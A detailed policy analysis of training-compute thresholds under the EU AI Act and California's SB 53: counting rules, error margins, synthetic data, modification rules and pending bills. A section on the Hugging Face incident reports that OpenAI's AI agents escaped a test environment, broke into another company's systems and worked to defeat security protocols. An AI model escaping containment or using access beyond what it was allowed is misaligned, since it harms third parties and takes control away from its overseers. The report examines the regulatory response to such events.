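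McCandlish also said that laboratories keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, and that disclosure harms Anthropic but the issue was important enough to justify it. The harm is believable but probably modest. Rivals learned that less than 10^26 FLOP can be enough to train a frontier model, which may save them some money, but they did not learn how to do it. A list of totals for each model would reveal more, because a rival could estimate a model's active parameters from its speed and price, then divide its total by six times that number to find roughly how many tokens Anthropic trained it on.

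## The EU AI Act: self-reported compute with a 30% margin of error

The EU AI Act requires a company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP to report the model's total training compute to the European Commission and describe how it counted, whereas Anthropic could publish an upper limit for its models without explaining its method. The Commission accepts a 30% error in the total, and its rules on what to include can change the total by about as much.

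### From the figure to legal duties

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. An openly licensed model with systemic risk also loses its exemption from some documentation duties.

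The two-week notification period can begin before training does, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute, because later training could push the model over. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains any approximations.

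A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it cannot use safety measures as an argument. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a stronger case with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 than with 5 × 10^25. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the provider's information was wrong, it can reverse its decision.

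If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model itself once it "becomes aware" of the model (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, ai-act-law.eu). It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the package in June, keeping the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, but left the compute rules in place. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the amendments, still contains the two-week deadline,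 and *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper from September, lists the threshold of 10^25 as in force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. Just before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

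Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties, and it opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

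The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision about any provider's compute figure. It also depends on companies for much of its information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU has no independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

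### The methods and the records

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to calculate training compute. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider may use the hardware-based estimate, the operation count or any other method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It must record the method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

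Erben and colleagues had recommended stricter reporting. They wanted providers to use both methods and average the results. They also wanted records of the chips used in each phase, the measured utilization, the training time and the model's architecture.

The choice of method matters because the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues examined, which is more than the 30% margin. Averaging the two estimates would still leave some cases unclear, because the study recommends the geometric mean in one chapter and the harmonic mean in an annex. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean (1.006 × 10^25) is just above the threshold and the harmonic mean (9.9 × 10^24) is just below it.

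The error from guessing utilization can also exceed the 30% margin. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got about 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold. At 30% utilization, which is also within the normal range, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 40% less.

The guidelines do specify that recomputed activations don't count and that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Either rule can change the compute total considerably.

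The Commission seems to have made a mistake in its condition for using the short formula, 6 × N × D. It considers the formula suitable for a dense model if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the passage length in tokens, which is true of practically every language model. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the Commission cites, compared the passage length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B meets the Commission's condition by a factor of tens of millions even on its longest passages, where the formula can miss more than half of the operations.

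### What counts toward cumulative compute

The European Commission generally asks providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Several of its examples differ from the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would mainly count computation that changes the final model's parameters or depends on the model's current state.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
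|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded output | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training models that the developer merges into one | Counts | Counts, with any shared training counted once |
| Training several models that become the starting point for a new one | Counts | Only the largest counts |
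| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Does not count if the teacher no longer changes |
| Training a helper model, such as one that scores answers | Does not count | Counts only if the two models learn from each other |
| Evaluations and abandoned experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

A model's compute total can change tenfold depending on how a rule counts the models it was built from. If a developer combines ten models of 10^24 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule counts 10^25 FLOP before any further training, while Erben and colleagues would count 10^24. They chose the lower figure for simplicity and because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities, but they acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way.

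The rule on teacher models matters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is just below the threshold. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train its specialist teachers would not count. The compute used to run them to guide the student model probably would, because the general rule covers it and no listed exception applies.

This broad definition applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so a model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

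### Synthetic data and an invented model

Recital 111, in the Act's introductory text, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute, and the Commission follows it. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the compute for all 100.

Erben and colleagues knew of the recital but still advised leaving out data that other developers could reuse. They compare it to human-written text, whose production nobody counts. It is also hard to tell which passages in a data set came from a model, or which model. And they didn't want the rules to treat companies that generate their own data differently from companies that acquire it elsewhere.

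Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and they come from a model with 200 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating five trillion tokens takes

2 × 200 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

| Case | Compute for synthetic data (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
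|---|---|---|
| Advice of Erben and colleagues | Not counted | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Commission, developer generates one trillion tokens and keeps them all | 4 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Commission, developer generates five trillion and keeps the best fifth | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Commission, same data but publicly accessible | Not counted | 9.0 × 10^24 |

Only the third case exceeds the threshold. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may not be able to distinguish it from other public material. As the last case shows, a developer could therefore get around the rule by publishing the data it had generated, which would lower its total.

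The rule is also hard to follow when another company's model generated the text, because the developer has to guess the model's size if that company keeps it secret. The total in the third case would be 9.5 × 10^24 if the model had 50 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, and 1.3 × 10^25 if it had 400 billion.

There is still good reason to count the compute used to generate some training data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the compute for this kind of data, because the positions depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The main disagreement is about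 text that one model writes and many others can use.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission.

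The Commission chose a fraction because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one in the same way. But this makes the modifier's duties depend on the original model's training compute, a figure held by another company. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

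The substitute limits can be much stricter. If another company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 with about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have used only about 5% of V3's compute and would not have become a provider. If DeepSeek had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate V3's total, the same work would have been more than five times the substitute limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP with Meta's compute figure and 3.3 × 10^24 without it. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create legal duties for companies that modify its models.

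Errors in the original figure also carry over to the limit for modifiers. If a developer reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP with a 30% margin, that limit could be from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that understates its compute lowers the limit for everyone who builds on its model.

The test also leaves a gap just below the threshold. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the company would not count as a provider under this test. The original developer isn't responsible for another company's changes either. Nobody would have to notify the Commission unless it found a significant change in the model on other grounds. The Commission says few modifications currently reach one third, and expects the rule to matter more as companies use more compute to modify models.

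### An efficiency claim in the official advice

Erben and colleagues also suggested that the formula's coefficient might need to be as low as 0.16, instead of 6, for one type of model. That number comes from an efficiency claim about the energy needed to run a model, and it doesn't hold for training compute.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *BitNet*, described a language model in which most of the parameters take only two values, +1 and −1, when the model processes text. Multiplying a number by +1 leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by −1 reverses its sign. The computer can therefore replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions. The researchers estimated the energy that this would save when a model with 30 billion parameters reads 512 tokens:

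| Model | Multiplications (joules) | Additions (joules) | Total (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit Transformer | 5.21 | 2.45 | 7.66 |
| BitNet | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The ordinary model uses 38.3 times as much energy, so Erben and colleagues divided 6 by 38.3 to get 0.16. They give the energies in picojoules, a unit a trillion times too small, but this doesn't affect the ratio.

BitNet reduces energy use much more than it reduces the number of operations. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and n columns by one with n rows and p columns normally takes m × n × p multiplications and m × (n − 1) × p additions. BitNet needs just as many additions, but only m × p + m × n multiplications, which it uses to rescale the results. For large matrices, this removes about half of all operations. In the ordinary model, removing every multiplication would cut the energy from 7.66 to 2.45 joules,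 a factor of about 3. The rest of the saving comes mainly from additions that use less energy but still count as one operation each. Wang and colleagues use estimates of 0.007 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.16 picojoules for adding two 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The energy figures also describe running a finished model, but the coefficient of 6 is for training, where BitNet saves less. During training, Wang and colleagues keep a high-precision copy of every parameter, because many updates are too small to turn a +1 into a −1. They also keep the gradients in high precision. The forward pass uses the +1 and −1 values, so it could take 1 operation per parameter instead of 2. In the backward pass, the step that carries the error to the preceding layer could also save 1 operation per parameter. The step that calculates each parameter's change still takes 2, because it multiplies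 gradients by activations, and neither is limited to two values.

A generous coefficient for training BitNet is therefore 4, or 5 if only the forward pass saves computation. It stays at 6 if the chips still multiply by the +1 and −1 values.

Dividing by energy also makes the count depend on the chip. With Wang and colleagues' figures for an older generation of chips, the same 30-billion-parameter model would have a coefficient of 0.19. A 6.7-billion-parameter model on the newer chips would have a coefficient of 0.21. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports a 71.4-fold energy saving for matrix multiplication, which would lower the coefficient to 0.08. A developer's training compute can't depend on how efficiently someone could later run the model.

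For a BitNet model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, a coefficient of 4 gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, while a coefficient of 0.16 gives 1.0 × 10^24, a tenth of it. With the lower coefficient, a BitNet model would reach 10^25 only when the ordinary formula gave 3.75 × 10^26, which is above even the American threshold.

Erben and colleagues also gave the sound advice to count the operations actually performed, which contradicts their coefficient. The Commission left the coefficient out of its guidelines, but its instruction to count all operations equally refers to floating-point precision and doesn't mention integers. A provider could therefore argue that BitNet's integer additions are not floating-point operations. Even without those additions, the backward pass would leave 3 or 4 operations per parameter per token, many times more than 0.16.

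### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission measures the margin as a share of the reported figure. If a provider reports R, the true total may lie between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. A reported 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore be as much as

1.3 × 0.8 × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold, although a provider with this estimate doesn't have to notify the Commission. To be certain that a model is below the threshold, the reported figure has to be less than

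10^25 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Training compute is certain to be above 10^25 FLOP only if the reported figure is more than 10^25 / 0.7, or 1.43 × 10^25. Two providers with identical models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP could report figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9, and both would be within the 30% margin.

| Model | Figure (FLOP) | Range with a 30% margin (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
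| Apertus | 6.7 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 to 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 | Above |

The Commission introduced the margin because compute is difficult to estimate precisely, especially before training ends. Honest errors would fall on both sides of the true value, but a provider close to the threshold has a reason to prefer a low estimate, since a slightly lower figure spares it evaluations and reporting. The standard is the provider's "best judgement", so to challenge an estimate, the AI Office would have to show that the provider did not believe it or that the provider's recorded assumptions were unreasonable.

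A developer's estimate can also fall within the margin when it leaves out compute that the guidelines require it to count. The hypothetical model with five trillion generated tokens has a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer ignored the rule on synthetic data, it would calculate 9.0 × 10^24 and would not notify the Commission. The margin around that figure extends to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the true total, so the figure would pass a test of accuracy.

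## California's SB 53: which models fall below the 10^26 line

Unlike the EU, California doesn't require a developer to document its compute estimate or show it to a regulator. Each developer decides for itself whether a model has crossed 10^26 FLOP, and most of the law's duties depend on the answer.

### What the law counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The total includes computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

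A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 line. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would owe no penalty under this law if it failed to publish its transparency report.

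The word "integer" closes the gap that the EU's wording leaves for models like BitNet, because integer additions count in California too.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill in its final amendments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly review, and the Legislature would have to make them.

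### What the text leaves open

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count operations, how accurate the total must be, or what records to keep. Near the threshold, each of these omissions can affect whether the law covers a model. The table shows three hypothetical models, each of which falls above or below 10^26 FLOP depending on one choice.

| Computation in doubt | Total without it (FLOP) | Total with it (FLOP) |
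|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers used in reinforcement learning | 9.7 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| Repeating the forward pass to save memory | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| Generating synthetic training text | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The first model took 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 3.6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. If generating an answer takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and training on it takes 6, a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute was used to generate answers. The law's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes that quarter, but a developer that applied the usual formula of 6 × active parameters × training tokens would leave it out.

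A literal reading of SB 53 favours counting repeated forward passes, because the chips perform those operations during training. The EU's guidelines exclude them. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because SB 53 mentions only the training run and later modifications.

The law is also unclear about models that two companies trained in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has used that much. A court might instead count the first company's compute toward the second company's total, which would put the second company over the threshold.

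### Who would notice a wrong figure

California doesn't require a notification like the EU's, so a developer that decides its model is below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute total isn't obviously a statement about risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and the state would normally have to prove that the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, using records the law doesn't require the developer to keep.

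Employees are the people most likely to reveal an error. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who tracks chip-hours may not qualify, and would then have to rely on an older California law. The committee's analysis describes that law as protecting any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a violation of a statute.

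Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a model exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4's training compute, for example, includes the threshold. SB 53 lets developers publish the required transparency information in a system card, which many release with new models anyway, so a system card doesn't show that the developer considers the model covered.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same threshold as California's, so a developer that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could leave it outside the main duties of all three. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois adds a yearly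 disclosure statement, but the Senate's version does not include a compute figure in it.

### When leading models stay below the threshold

If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Anthropic says, SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier models. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because one larger model is enough, even if the company never released it or hasn't finished training it. The law sets no expiry date for this status. A frontier developer has different duties for its larger and smaller models.

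| Duty | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Smaller model from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes | No |
| Cover the model in the safety framework (large developers) | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Avoid misleading statements about the model's catastrophic risk | Yes | Not under this law |
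| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than its other rules because they refer to foundation models of any size, but they apply only to frontier developers. A company that has never started a training run above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53's rules for developers, however capable its models are and however much it earns.

A company can voluntarily apply its safety framework to smaller models, and the public can read what it chooses to publish. But incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in January 2027. An outsider who hears of no incident involving a model can't tell whether none occurred, the company had no duty to report one, or it filed a confidential report.

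In SB 53's findings, the Legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The findings don't address the possibility that frontier models might themselves need less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. However, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's web page about a bill to strengthen SB 53, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), states that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that a state report from November describes the incident as outside the law's scope.

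Training compute is only one possible reason an incident might not have to be reported under SB 53. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and most of the categories involve severe harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. A break-in that caused less harm could qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

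OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the break-in even if every model involved had used 10^27 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold without changing the definition of an incident would not close this gap. The committee's analysis shows that the gap exists partly because lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order led to the November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

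*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, announced a report recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The report also recommends more incident reporting and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The release doesn't mention the compute threshold. If the baseline standards covered every AI company, an error in a model's compute figure near 10^26 FLOP would matter less, because a model below that level would still have to meet those standards.

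The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published its own advice a week earlier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the choice of which companies the law should cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The title refers to the idea behind SB 53, that companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check their claims. But the law gives the state no routine way to check the compute figure that determines whether a company has to disclose anything.

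### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a federal bill that uses this threshold and that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". However, he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

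On 30 November, Sacks said that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Compliance costs would then fall on developers of much weaker models, and large laboratories could absorb those costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks's figure and Anthropic's lead to opposite conclusions about whether the current law covers the leading models. If leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, they exceed the present threshold by a factor of ten, and lowering it would mainly add weaker models. If some leading models take less than 10^26, the present threshold does not cover them.

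Neither side has published a calculation, and the EconoTimes article gives no source for the 10^27 figure, though it is physically plausible. At 40% utilization, 300,000 H100 chips would reach it in a little over three months, which would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. A rich company could therefore do such a run, but this doesn't show that one has. Both figures could also be correct, since Anthropic was describing most of its own releases and Sacks may have had the largest runs of other companies in mind.

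Sacks is right that a 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer singles out giant companies. On the same assumptions, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Meta had already passed it in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's proposal responds by exempting smaller developers based on company size, which would give them much of the protection Sacks wants the compute threshold to provide.

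How well that works depends on how the law measures size. SB 53 uses revenue, which is a poor test for this purpose. An established software company could earn $500 million from other products and train one modest model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have the same duties as a leading AI laboratory. Start-ups can also outgrow any limit, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

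Anthropic's better argument concerns efficiency. SB 53 became law about 1.2 years before the dispute peaked in December 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP by then to keep covering the same capabilities. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall per year, it would have to be 6 × 10^24. Cutting it to 10^25 would match a 6.8-fold fall per year, which is faster than most published estimates but well within their range. A regulator could also justify the cut more simply, by arguing that 10^26 was too high from the start.

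### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would rewrite much of SB 53. The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its text. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also reports that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports covering more companies, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

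The bill replaces the revenue test with a spending test, under which a large developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The software company with one modest model would probably avoid the strictest duties, but some requirements would apply to every developer above the compute threshold. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against this bill than against a proposal limited to large developers.

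Assembly Bill 1 also addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Bauer-Kahan says the bill would make incidents like those of the summer reportable, generally within 24 hours. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, where they might be able to see training records that the state can't see now.

California's threshold would then equal the EU's higher one, but a model's compute total might still differ between the two jurisdictions. If the bill keeps SB 53's wording on what to count, the compute used to generate private synthetic data could put a model above the threshold in Europe but arguably not in California.

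Another bill introduced that day, Senate Bill 27, would limit the share of compute that laboratories can use for AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz. Enforcing such a limit would require compute figures for experiments and abandoned runs, which neither SB 53 nor the EU includes in a model's total.

Federal law could supersede these plans. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced the bill. OpenAI has suggested instead that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." Unless Congress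 changed the definition, this approach would make 10^26 FLOP the national threshold.

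## How much error a threshold can tolerate, and how a figure can be checked

A wrong compute figure changes a company's legal duties only if it puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold. How often that happens depends on how large the errors are, how many models are near the threshold, and whether the errors tend to go in one direction.

### From error to misclassification

Take a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's higher threshold. Compute estimates come from multiplying uncertain inputs, so it is reasonable to treat their errors as log-normal. An estimate is then as likely to be more than double the true figure as to be less than half of it. Suppose the true figure is within a factor of k of the estimate 90% of the time. The chance that it is below the threshold is

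P = Φ(−1.645 × ln 2 / ln k)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below the point z standard deviations from the mean, and 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean on each side. The range for figures that Epoch AI rates "Confident" is k = 3, which makes P equal to Φ(−1.04), or 15%.

| 90% range | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 is below 10^25 | Estimate needed for 95% certainty that it is above (FLOP) |
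|---|---|---|
| 30% (the EU's margin, treated as a 90% range) | Under 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 3 | 15% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 10 | 31% | 10^26 |
| Factor of 31 | 37% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

If outside estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 31, an estimate of twice the threshold is only modest evidence that a model is above it. Better accuracy solves most of this problem, except for models very close to the threshold. Even if estimates are accurate to within 30%, a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a 27% chance of being below 10^25.

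### How many models are near the threshold

If no models were near a threshold, large errors would do little harm. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each level of training compute. They projected total AI compute, assigned part to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

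| Training compute (FLOP) | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Subtracting the 2026 median for models above 10^26 FLOP from the median for models above 10^25 leaves about 53 models between the two levels. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 16 of them are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 6 are within 30% of the 10^25 threshold.

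The same assumption gives a rough number of misclassified models. Suppose the models just below the threshold are as closely spaced as those just above it. With n models per factor of ten, the expected number that are above the threshold but appear to be below it is

0.4 × n × log₁₀(k) / 1.645

For n = 53 and k = 3, about six models would be wrongly placed below the threshold and about six above it. With a factor of 10, there would be about 13 errors in each direction, and with a 30% range, one or two.

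The problem grows as more companies train large models. The forecast puts 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and an error of a factor of 3 would misplace about ten in each direction. Fewer models are near the American threshold now, but by the end of 2028 there would be 54 between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, about as many as are above the EU's threshold in 2026.

These counts are approximate. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many lesser-known ones, so they expect their medians to be too low. Their intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the forecast to data that included those years. The counts also include models that their developers may never offer in Europe. If better methods let leading developers stay under 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic says it mostly has, more models would fall between the two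 thresholds.

The harm from a misclassification depends on whether a model is wrongly covered or wrongly missed, and on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a model has little downside, because a company covered by accident only has some extra paperwork. Rules that restrict a model's release would need more careful justification.

A regulator can account for this difference when choosing which companies to question. If missing a model that should be covered is four times as bad as questioning a company unnecessarily, the regulator should ask about any model with at least a 20% chance of being above the threshold. That means starting at 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP for estimates with a factor-of-3 range, and at 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP for estimates with a 30% range.

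### Errors that do not cancel out

The calculation so far assumes that errors are random, like those from guessing a chip's utilization. Better data reduces such errors, but it does not help when two people count different things.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a data centre's operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Both numbers are correct, so a rule such as the EU's is needed to determine which one counts under the law.

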